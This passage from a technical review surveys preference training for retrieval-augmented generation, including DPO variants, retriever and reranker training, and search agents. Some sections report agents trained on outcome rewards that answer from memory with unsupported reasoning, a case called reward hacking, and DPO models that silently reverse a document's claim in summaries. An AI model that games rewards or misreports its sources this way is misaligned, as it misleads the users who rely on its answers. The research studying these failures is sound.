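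Pairs from questions that the model answered correctly in only some orders mattered most. Without them, Llama's average with one retriever fell from 53.0 to 42.5, below plain RAG. The "I don't know" pairs had little effect on accuracy but taught the model to abstain. It abstained on 21.8% of questions for which it had neither evidence nor knowledge, and on almost none when trained without the pairs that preferred "I don't know".

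Training reduced the sensitivity to document order but did not remove it. Reordering the other documents could still produce a wrong answer in 28.3% of cases when the useful document came first and in 73.0% when it came last.

### RIMS: several pairs for one question

Small models are especially easy to distract, and developers may want to use several pairs from each question to train them. An earlier method, RoseRAG, keeps only the hardest pair, which consists of the least probable chosen answer and the most probable rejected one. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RIMS*, use all the candidates but give the hard ones more weight. They combine the log-probabilities a₁ to a_n of the rejected answers with

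LSE(a₁, …, a_n) = (1/τ) · log[exp(τ·a₁) + … + exp(τ·a_n)]

For chosen answers, RIMS reverses the signs of the log-probabilities before combining them, then reverses the sign of the result, so that the least probable answer counts most. Suppose two chosen answers have log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and τ is 1. The combined value is −12.13, and the answer at −12 gets 88% of the weight in the update, whereas RoseRAG would use only that answer. A larger τ brings RIMS closer to RoseRAG. The weights in RIMS also change as the policy learns, while RoseRAG chooses its pair once, before training.

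The model generates its own preference training data. To produce the chosen answers, it is given the correct answer and explains how to reach it from the documents. The team keeps the explanations that end with the correct answer. The rejected answers are the model's ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) outputs.

The tests were four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The table gives average exact-match scores in percent.

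| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 14.8 | 21.0 |
| RoseRAG | 30.3 | 36.1 |
| RIMS | 33.7 | 37.5 |

Preference training roughly doubled the scores, but much of the gain came from one dataset, MultiHopRAG, where Qwen rose from 7.4% to 52.6%. Training used 80% of that dataset's questions and testing used others from it, so the model may have learned the dataset's answer format as well as how to use documents.

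The weighting itself helps only slightly. On MultiHopRAG, RIMS scored 50.8% with three candidates per question and 52.4% with four, compared with 48.0% and 50.6% when all candidates had equal weight. With 500 test questions, these differences could be due to chance.

### Short answers, small models and missing controls

The models trained in these experiments all have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may cope better with irrelevant or conflicting documents before special training, which would leave less room for improvement.

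Most of the questions also have short factual answers, and the usual score checks whether the output contains the reference answer, so an output can pass and still include unsupported claims. PA-RAG's citation scores and Ext2Gen's questions asking for explanations and opinions are partial exceptions. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) moves further from short facts, with 2,000 questions about AI policy documents on matters such as compliance and the views of different stakeholders. People compared pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, which was then trained on their choices with DPO. A program could not easily label such pairs, because there is no single correct phrase to look for.

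Few of the experiments separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. RPO and DPO are compared using the same filter, and PA-RAG and SFT using the same chosen answers. Stable-RAG is compared with standard DPO using the same loss but different pairs. A fuller test would train the same model with each of SFT, DPO and RPO, once on filtered conflicts and once on unfiltered questions. Yan and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered data only for SFT, where filtering raised the average more than the document term later did.

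## Preference training of the retriever and the reranker

A generator can use only the documents that the retriever and reranker put in its prompt. Developers usually train both to find documents that match a question's topic, but these documents do not always help the generator answer. Preference training can narrow the gap between matching the topic and helping the generator by using pairs of documents or document sets instead of pairs of answers.

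### Relevant documents that do not help

In *GainRAG*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrieved 100 passages for each question in two datasets and had a language model answer with one passage at a time. When the passage contained the right answer, the model still answered wrongly nearly half the time. It gave most of its correct answers with passages that did not contain the answer, although some of these correct answers probably came from the model's memory.

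*Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Who discovered penicillin?" A standard reranker may favour a long historical article, even though a short timeline entry may be more useful to the generator.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the usefulness of document d to a particular model as

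u(d) = accuracy with d − accuracy without any document

For a single question, a passage's score is 1 if adding it changes the model's answer from wrong to right, −1 if it changes the answer from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. On two of the datasets tested, only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence were useful to a given model. The other half were not necessarily bad, because even a perfect passage scores 0 if the model already answers correctly without it.

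On NQ, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.2% of questions correctly without documents, 58.1% with the top 20 retrieved passages, 70.5% with the passages that people had marked, and 80.3% with the passages that were useful to it by this definition. The last figure is an upper bound, since finding those passages requires knowing the right answers.

### DPA-RAG: sorting documents by their effect

DPA-RAG, an early method of this kind, labels documents by their effect on the generator's answer. In *Understand What LLM Needs*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had the generator answer each training question without any documents, and then with each of the four documents that the retriever ranked 1st, 25th, 50th and 100th.

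| | Right with the document | Wrong with the document |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | Discard | Harmful |
| **Wrong without it** | Helpful | Discard |

Only about 20% of questions had at least one helpful or harmful document, so the team used GPT-3.5 to write variations of these questions. They then trained a reranker with three losses. The first trains it to classify documents as helpful or harmful, and the second moves its internal representations of questions closer to those of helpful documents. The third is the reward-model loss with documents in place of answers.

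The preference order for this loss comes from combining the generator's score for each document with the retriever's similarity score. The team also trained the generator to recognise helpful documents before a final round of SFT.

With Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.0% on NQ and from 63.9% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. Removing the trained reranker lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 3.6 points, and removing the generator's extra training stage lowered it by 1.7 and 2.2, so the reranker contributed more.

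### GainRAG: measuring the change in probability

Labels based on right and wrong answers miss smaller effects, such as a document that makes the right answer more likely without making it the most likely. GainRAG uses the generator's probabilities instead. For each token of the correct answer, it adjusts the probability p(with) that the generator assigns when it sees the passage, using the probability p(without) that it assigns from the question alone:

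adjusted p ∝ p(with) · [p(with) / p(without)]^α, with α = 0.5

Suppose that there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 20% without documents. Passage A raises this to 50% and passage B lowers it to 10%. The correction, which is meant to remove the influence of the model's memory, changes these probabilities to 67% and 7%. In this simple case, it widens the gap between the passages but cannot change which one ranks higher, because both have the same baseline.

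Jiang and colleagues convert these values into a target distribution over passages, here 86% for A and 14% for B. They train a small reranker, called the selector, to match this distribution by minimising the KL divergence. The candidates also include a background passage that the generator writes itself, in case no retrieved passage helps. The generator then answers using only the highest-ranked passage.

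Llama 3 8B supplied the training labels for about 14,000 questions and generated the answers in the tests. The table gives the average of two accuracy measures, in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 32.5 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary reranker | 36.6 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary reranker, self-written passage | 35.0 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Trained selector | 39.2 | 26.0 | 41.1 |
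| Trained selector, self-written passage | 40.8 | 30.2 | 41.6 |

The ordinary reranker made results on NQ much worse, but its trained version improved them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding the self-written passage helped more than training did, so part of GainRAG's improvement there comes from avoiding retrieval. On some datasets, the selector improved the answers even though its top passage contained the correct answer less often than the retriever's.

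### DPO with scores instead of probabilities

A retriever gives documents scores instead of writing them token by token, but DPO can still train it. Suppose the retriever chooses document d for question q with a probability proportional to exp(s(q, d)), where s is its score. The normalising constant cancels, as in ordinary DPO, which leaves

L = −log sigmoid(β · {[s(q, d₊) − s(q, d₋)] − [s_ref(q, d₊) − s_ref(q, d₋)]})

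Here d₊ is the preferred document, d₋ is the other, and s_ref is the score from a frozen copy of the retriever.

BPO-RAG applies this loss to sets of passages. Cao (2026), in *Bi-Level Preference Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieves 50 passages and makes an altered set by dropping, shuffling or adding some. A generator answers using each set, and the set that gives the better answer is preferred. A set's score is the sum of its passages' scores. After training the retriever, Cao freezes it and trains the generator with ordinary DPO on pairs of answers.

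Scoring a set of passages with a sum cannot capture how they complement each other, because each passage adds the same amount whatever the others contain. The paper nevertheless argues that scoring whole sets does capture this. The method also needs reference answers to judge the generated answers, although the paper calls it label-free.

On NQ, the reported F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rises from 0.471 to 0.508 after retriever training and to 0.569 after both stages. These results need independent confirmation, because the paper is a two-page student abstract and does not explain two patterns in them. The full method's relative gains are almost identical on three quite different datasets, at 20.7% to 20.8%. Training only the generator also reportedly improves the retriever's recall by about 2.5%, although this stage does not change the retriever.

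### Lean Finder: preferences from people who search

In the methods above, the generator's answers determine which documents are preferred. Lean Finder, a search engine for mathematicians, gets its preferences partly from its users. It searches for theorems and definitions written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) first trained it on 1.4 million pairs of queries and Lean statements, then applied the DPO loss above with the similarity between query and statement as the score.

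The DPO data contains 1,154 triplets, each with a query, a preferred statement and a rejected one. They come from three sources:

- Users voted individual search results up or down.
- Users compared results from Lean Finder and another search engine without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then picked out the helpful and unhelpful statements.
- GPT-4o judged Lean Finder's results for questions from a Lean discussion forum.

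In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed with users in 58 of the 63 cases where they preferred one search engine. It recognised only 15 of the 37 cases where users called the results a tie or found both bad.

Using similarities makes this a weaker form of DPO. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between two statements' similarities can change by at most 4. With β at 0.1, the loss can fall only from 0.693 to 0.513, and the weight on each pair stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Training therefore focuses much less than ordinary DPO on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Lu and colleagues also kept the original search loss during this stage to keep the small dataset from damaging general performance.

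Five experienced Lean users ranked results for 128 real queries. Lean Finder placed among their top three choices 81.6% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the other search engine and 54.1% for GPT-4o. Most of the system's training came before DPO, so these figures do not measure the effect of preference training alone. Participants also chose the final version more often than one trained without DPO.

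### Replacing the generator

A retriever trained to suit one generator may suit another less well. Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They identified which passages were useful to Llama 3.1 8B and to three sizes of Qwen3, then gave each model the passages selected for the others. Every model did best with its own passages, second best with those people had marked, and worst with another model's. The Qwen3 models did better with one another's passages than with Llama's.

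This test probably overstates the problem. If a model can already answer a question without a passage, no passage counts as useful to it, so its list for that question is empty. Another model that can't answer the question then gets no help from the list, even if both models would benefit from the same kind of passage. The test also used passages selected with the correct answers, not the output of a trained retriever.

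Trained rerankers appear to transfer better. Wu and colleagues trained theirs with a version of PPO, using the quality of a frozen generator's answers as the reward. The reranker picks documents one at a time, and its advantage at each step depends on how much the generator's answers improve over those it gives with the original reranker's choices. They report that the trained reranker also helped other generators, including GPT-4o. Even with the original generator, the benefit was modest, and the share of exactly correct answers rose by 0.1 to 1.4 points for three of the rerankers they trained.

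Zhang and colleagues also found that every model answered best with passages that a stronger model, rather than the model itself, had selected as useful. Current training may therefore teach mostly what makes a passage useful to any model, which would explain why it transfers to a different generator with little loss.

Results for several generators do not necessarily show whether a retriever trained for one generator helps another. DPA-RAG improved six generators, but it takes its labels from the same generator that writes the answers. GainRAG also used one model for both labels and answers. A direct test would pair a new generator with three versions of one retriever: the original, one trained for the old generator, and one trained for the new generator.

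Lu and colleagues replaced the retriever in REALProver, a system that writes proofs step by step, with Lean Finder. Lean Finder had beaten the original retriever in search tests, but the share of problems REALProver solved stayed at 52.0% on one benchmark. It fell from 23.7% to 23.1% and from 51.1% to 49.6% on two others. They suggest that the proof-writing model may have adapted to its original retriever, or that something other than the retriever limited its performance.

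### When the model runs its own searches

A search agent writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them and decides whether to search again. This makes a passage's usefulness harder to measure, because datasets have reference answers for the user's question but not for the agent's own queries. A passage can also answer the current query well and still mislead the agent's later reasoning.

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) selects positive training examples by testing 20 candidate passages for each query. A 72-billion-parameter model scores each passage's relevance from 0 to 100. The agent also continues from each passage until it reaches a final answer. Passages that lead to a correct answer rank first, and relevance breaks ties. The top passage becomes the positive example only if it led to a correct answer and scored at least 60 for relevance.

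The agent and retriever then train in turns. PPO trains the agent with the retriever fixed, and the improved agent writes new queries for training the retriever. Liu and colleagues report that this retriever outperformed other retrievers when paired with several search agents and reduced the number of searches. The drawback is the computation needed to finish the agent's work 20 times for every query.

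### Correct answers with unsupported reasoning

Developers usually train search agents with a reward for the correct final answer. An agent can earn this reward by answering from memory and ignoring the documents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) attributes this behavior partly to training questions whose evidence is missing from the document collection. A lucky guess on such a question can still earn the reward, so training reinforces guessing.

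*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents' reasoning drew on what they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, a model judge found that it did in only 56% of cases for Search-R1 and 59% for ReSearch, two agents trained on outcomes. Without scores from before training, these figures do not show that outcome training caused the problem.

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) provides that comparison for a 7-billion-parameter medical agent. The reward function checks every claim in the agent's summary of the evidence against the documents cited for it. If any claim fails, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer and receives a penalty. Excluding two small terms for relevant and economical searching, a correct answer whose claims have an average support score of 0.9 receives a reward of 1.45. A correct answer with one unsupported claim receives −0.25, less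 than the 0.45 for a wrong answer with well-supported claims.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| SFT, then reward for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |
| Full reward, but unsupported claims don't cancel credit for a correct answer | 75.0 | 12.8 |

Outcome training made answers more accurate while nearly doubling the share of unsupported claims. Replacing the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones lowered the outcome-trained agent's accuracy by 5 points and the fully trained agent's by 17, which suggests that the outcome-trained agent relied much more on memory. GPT-5.5, which did not supply the training reward, judged whether the claims were supported, and physicians confirmed its judgements on a sample.

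The effect may be smaller on questions a model cannot answer from memory. Chen and colleagues also note that their reward measures whether the documents support the stated claims, not whether the documents influenced the answer.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a small reward for reasoning that uses the retrieved information. It raised Search-R1's average faithfulness score over seven datasets from 0.61 to 0.70 and its accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. The faithfulness gain is less certain than the accuracy gain because the same reward model provided the training signal and the faithfulness scores. When they applied the reward from the start of training instead of phasing it in, faithfulness reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, although accuracy was no lower than without the reward.

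*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes giving extra credit for well-supported reasoning only when the final answer is correct. A correct answer with poor support still earns credit for being correct, which it would lose under MedAgent-R1's reward.

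## Does general preference alignment help when retrieval is added?

Many developers build RAG systems with a chat model that has already had preference training on ordinary prompts, without retrieved documents, instead of training a model specially for retrieval. It is still unclear whether this preference training helps when retrieval is added, because each available study covers only part of the question.

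### Additive, overlapping or opposed

Suppose a developer tests an SFT model and the same model after preference training, each with and without retrieval. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain from retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| SFT, then preference training | 32 | 49 | 17 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 17 − 20 = −3 points. If it were zero, the benefits of preference training and retrieval would add up, and the last score would be 52. A score of 51 would mean that the benefits overlap, perhaps because both fix some of the same errors. The actual score is 49, which means that preference training helps without documents but hurts with them.

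A small interaction can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. If preference training raised accuracy from 30% to 40% without retrieval and from 80% to 87% with it, the interaction would again be −3 points. But preference training would have removed 14% of the errors without retrieval and 35% with it, so by that measure it would have helped more when retrieval was added. The choice of scale matters much less when the effect of preference training changes sign with retrieval, as in the table.

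### Reasons to expect help or harm

There are plausible arguments in both directions, and researchers have measured some of the proposed effects better than others.

| Possible effect of preference training | Expected result with retrieval | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions better, including instructions to abstain | Better use of documents and fewer guesses | Measured only for SFT and preference training combined |
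| The model trusts whatever is in its prompt | Better answers with good documents, worse with false ones | Measured on single documents, with results that mostly point the other way |
| The model favours fluent answers over supported ones | More claims that the documents do not support | Indirect, from tests of reward models |
| The model drifts from the behaviour that the retriever was trained to serve | Less useful documents | Not measured for preference training |

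### Base models against chat models

In an early comparison, post-training appeared to reduce accuracy. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, gave four base models and their instruction-tuned versions one to ten retrieved documents per question. The prompt told the models to extract the answer, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it. On average, the base models were about 20% more accurate in relative terms.

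Much of this gap comes from the test, which limited answers to NQ questions to 15 tokens. A chat model can use more than half of those on an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is". Llama 2 7B's base version led its chat version by 9.2 points on NQ, but the lead shrank to 3.4 points when the prompt also asked for supporting evidence and the limit was 200 tokens. These figures are for the chat model without its usual chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. With the template, its answers were so wordy that it never scored above 3.4% under the 15-token limit.

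The chat model was better at abstaining. When a single retrieved document lacked the answer to a TriviaQA question, it replied "NO-RES" about 30% of the time, while the base model rarely did. Base models often answered such questions correctly from memory, which raised their accuracy but broke the instruction to abstain. Removing the option to abstain did not close the accuracy gap, so abstention does not fully explain it.

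The comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training because the chat models had also been through SFT. It also has no condition without documents, so it cannot show whether adding retrieval changes the difference between the models.

SFT can itself change how a model uses documents. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that prompts whose answers depend on a supplied text were rare in three instruction datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning on answers a model already knows makes it rely more on memory. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training on text-dependent tasks made a 7-billion-parameter chat model more faithful to its sources but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. A fair test of preference training therefore has to compare the same SFT model with and without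 that training.

### SFT and DPO checkpoints reading the same document

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They tested models from before and after the DPO stage, using 940 pairs of documents they wrote to differ only in their central claim. One version agrees with what models generally believe and the other contradicts it. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the model has to summarise the document. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if the model adds a separate note of disagreement.

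The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries for agreeable documents minus the share for contradictory ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

RLVR changed the Tülu 3 gaps only slightly, to 23.2 and 31.4.

The kind of error also changed. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation and social bias, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model summarised 90.9% of contradictory documents faithfully after SFT and 36.3% after DPO. The share of summaries that reversed the document's claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

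This counts against the idea that preference training makes a model rely too much on its prompt. As described earlier, DPO made Olmo 3 7B abandon correct answers more often when a user challenged them. Here a DPO model from the same family more often gave its own answer instead of the document's when the two conflicted. Training that makes a model defer more to users evidently need not make it defer more to documents.

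As with the knowledge conflicts described earlier, overriding a document can help if the document is false but does harm if the model's memory is out of date. But if the user asks what a report concluded, reversing its conclusion is wrong whether or not the report is correct.

The effect is much weaker on other topics. When the task was to answer a question from the document in one sentence, the average gap across 19 open models was 30.6 points on safety-related topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on subjective topics, where models have no strong prior answer. The style of the document also matters. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave many unfaithful summaries, but these usually weakened the claim and almost never reversed it.

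### Is the preference data responsible?

Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference data penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that the model generalises from this. To test the role of safety data, they trained 8-billion-parameter models using the Tülu 3 recipe, with and without that data. DPO widened the gap from 9.7 to 21.8 points with the safety data and from 8.7 to 20.2 without it.

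Safety data therefore accounts for little of the overall increase. Removing it made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related topics but slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics, which offset part of the improvement. The Tülu 3 reward model also scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on safety-related topics, compared with 97.4% on subjective topics, so the training signal does not generally reward overriding the source.

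Rerunning only the DPO stage with faithful summaries of contradictory documents as the chosen answers reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Changing the preference data can therefore reduce the problem, though the original pairs may not have caused all of it.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* also suggests that the content of the training data matters more than whether training includes a preference or reinforcement learning stage. Most of the GRPO runs described earlier used ordinary questions with documents. They improved the model's answers to those questions but didn't make it much more likely to follow a document that contradicted its memory. DPO's large gain came from preference pairs about such conflicts, and the gain was only 9 points on a different dataset.

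### Which documents the model uses

Preference training can also change which documents a model uses. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tested whether traits such as length predict when a model will answer from a supplied text. After SFT, models were more likely to use texts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question.

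The effect of DPO varied. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on OLMo 2's preference data, it returned these tendencies to roughly their level before SFT. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Tülu 3 data, it strengthened the tendency to use texts worded like the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to how the chosen and rejected responses differ in each dataset. The gap in their word overlap with the question was 0.031 in the Tülu 3 data and 0.008 in the OLMo 2 data. Other causes are possible, because the comparison covers only two datasets and the models differ in size. The pattern was also less consistent on a fact-checking task.

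A preference for texts worded like the question could matter in RAG, because retrievers often favour the same texts. A document that repeats the question's words without answering it could then mislead both the retriever and the generator. The study did not test this, since it gave models a text directly, without running a retriever.

The smaller model also followed false texts at about the same rate throughout training. On two sets of questions with texts that contradicted common knowledge, it gave the text's answer about 80% to 90% of the time during both SFT and DPO. The Tülu 3 models changed sharply, but the two results may be compatible. Zahraei and colleagues found that larger models override documents more, with a gap of 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. A 1-billion-parameter model may therefore show little of the effect.

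### Do general reward models recognise good RAG answers?

If general preferences carry over to retrieval, a reward model trained on ordinary answers should also recognise good answers based on retrieved documents. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built the first benchmark for this, *RAG-RewardBench*. They took questions from 18 datasets, retrieved documents with six retrievers and had 24 language models write answers. Four commercial models scored the answers, and the team discarded prompts on which they disagreed too much. In each of the final 1,485 pairs, the two answers' average scores differ by one to two points on a five-point scale. The labels had a correlation of 0.84 with human judgements on a sample of 300 pairs.

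Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the benchmark covers four situations specific to RAG:

- In multi-hop reasoning, the better answer correctly combines facts from several documents.
- In citation, it cites the right source for each claim, without missing or unnecessary citations.
- In abstention, the documents do not contain enough information, and the better answer admits this.
- In conflict, some documents contain false information that GPT-4o invented, and the better answer is not misled by it.

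The table shows how often four of the 45 scorers picked the better answer, in percent. Guessing would get 50%.

| Scorer | General helpfulness | Multi-hop | Citation | Abstention | Conflict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B (best overall) | 85.9 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 78.6 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
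| Tülu 3 8B, by its own probabilities | 66.8 | 56.2 | 63.7 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 55.1 |

General preference training carries over only partly to retrieval. Averaged over all the scorers, accuracy was about 10 points lower on citations than on general helpfulness. On the harmlessness questions, which include requests for private information in the documents, the Tülu 3 reward model picked the better answer only 30.3% of the time, so it usually picked the harmful one.

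Jin and colleagues note that the top reward models exceed 90% on general benchmarks. Some of the drop from that level probably comes from their choice of close pairs. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o, one of the four judges, agreed with the final labels only 69.2% of the time when it compared the answers directly.

The last row of the table is weak evidence about the answers an aligned model would write because, as with the ranking accuracies discussed earlier, a policy's probabilities depend on length and wording as well as quality. The benchmark also has no score for the Tülu 3 SFT model, so it doesn't show whether DPO improved or worsened the ranking.

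The same problem affects the team's conclusion that RAG models need preference training. In their tests, fine-tuning models for RAG improved their ranking of the pairs by only about 0.6 points. But Tülu 3 8B, which had general preference training, also ranked the pairs only slightly better than chance.

The scores have some practical value for reward models. Jin and colleagues had two Llama models write 32 answers to each question and used seven reward models to pick the best. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark's multi-hop pairs tended to pick more accurate answers (average correlation 0.80). Later work has extended this testing to judges that write their verdicts. One example is the 2025 benchmark ContextualJudgeBench, cited in *SLMJury* (2026).

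### Retrieving preferred answers instead of facts

*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) is the one study that tested both SFT and preference-trained models with and without retrieval, so the interaction between preference training and retrieval can be calculated. It compared a Llama 3 8B SFT model with versions trained by DPO, PPO, SimPO and RTO, a method that combines ideas from DPO and PPO. For each prompt, plain retrieval added similar preferred answers from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the preference training. These answers show the model what a good response looks like, whereas RAG normally supplies facts.

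The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent and MT-Bench scores out of 10. Each interaction is the method's gain from retrieval minus the SFT model's gain.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, alone | With retrieval | Interaction | MT-Bench, alone | With retrieval | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.2 | 13.3 | | 5.74 | 5.97 | |
| DPO | 14.5 | 21.8 | +8.3 | 6.00 | 6.12 | −0.11 |
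| PPO | 18.3 | 27.8 | +10.4 | 6.22 | 6.45 | 0.00 |
| SimPO | 16.9 | 19.7 | +3.7 | 5.84 | 5.74 | −0.33 |
| RTO | 36.2 | 36.6 | +1.3 | 6.54 | 6.75 | −0.02 |

Retrieval did not help every model; it slightly lowered the SFT model's win rate and SimPO's MT-Bench score. All four interactions between alignment and retrieval are positive on AlpacaEval 2, where those for DPO and PPO are large, but they are zero or negative on MT-Bench.

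Halloran suggests that retrieved examples remind a model of what it learned in preference training. This could explain the AlpacaEval results, but factual documents would not work the same way. Neither benchmark tests whether an answer agrees with its sources.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compares four open models with versions whose refusals had been disabled, and tests how retrieval affects the safety of each. Retrieval made the models less safe across all the alignment methods. The study comes close to the missing comparison of models with and without preference training, but disabling refusals in a finished model is not the same as leaving out that training, and safety scores are weak evidence of how accurate the answers are.

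### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with one SFT model and train a copy of it on ordinary preference pairs. Both models would then answer the same questions without documents, with helpful documents, with irrelevant ones and with false ones. The documents would have to be identical for both models. This gives three interactions, one for each kind of document, and the proposed mechanisms predict different patterns:

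- If preference training increases trust in the prompt, the aligned model should gain more from helpful documents and lose more to false ones.
- If it strengthens the model's own beliefs, the aligned model should resist false documents better but gain less from those that correct its memory.
- If it mainly improves instruction following, the clearest benefit should be more abstention when the documents are irrelevant and the model does not know the answer.

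An average over all the documents could hide these effects. If preference training added 2 points with helpful documents and subtracted 8 with false ones, the overall effect would be zero in a system where a fifth of the documents were false.

The test also needs to measure support separately from accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' study of search agents, Search-R1 answered 48.0% of NQ questions correctly and DeSA-7B answered 46.8%, but a model judge found that their reasoning used the retrieved information in 69% of cases for Search-R1 and 26% for DeSA-7B. For false documents, the test should include some questions about the truth and others about what the document claims, to distinguish useful scepticism from misreporting.

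Measuring a small interaction precisely takes many questions. The invented scores at the start of this section give an interaction of −3 points. With 1,000 questions, its standard error would be about 3 points if the four sets of results were independent. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 9,300 questions under the same assumption, but fewer would probably be enough because both models answer the same questions.

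The first version of this experiment would need no training, since the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are public. Repeating the preference stage several times would then show whether a result depends on one training run. To test for drift away from the retriever, researchers could compare a retriever trained on the SFT model's answers with an ordinary one. If drift is a problem, the trained retriever's advantage should shrink when the aligned model replaces the SFT model.
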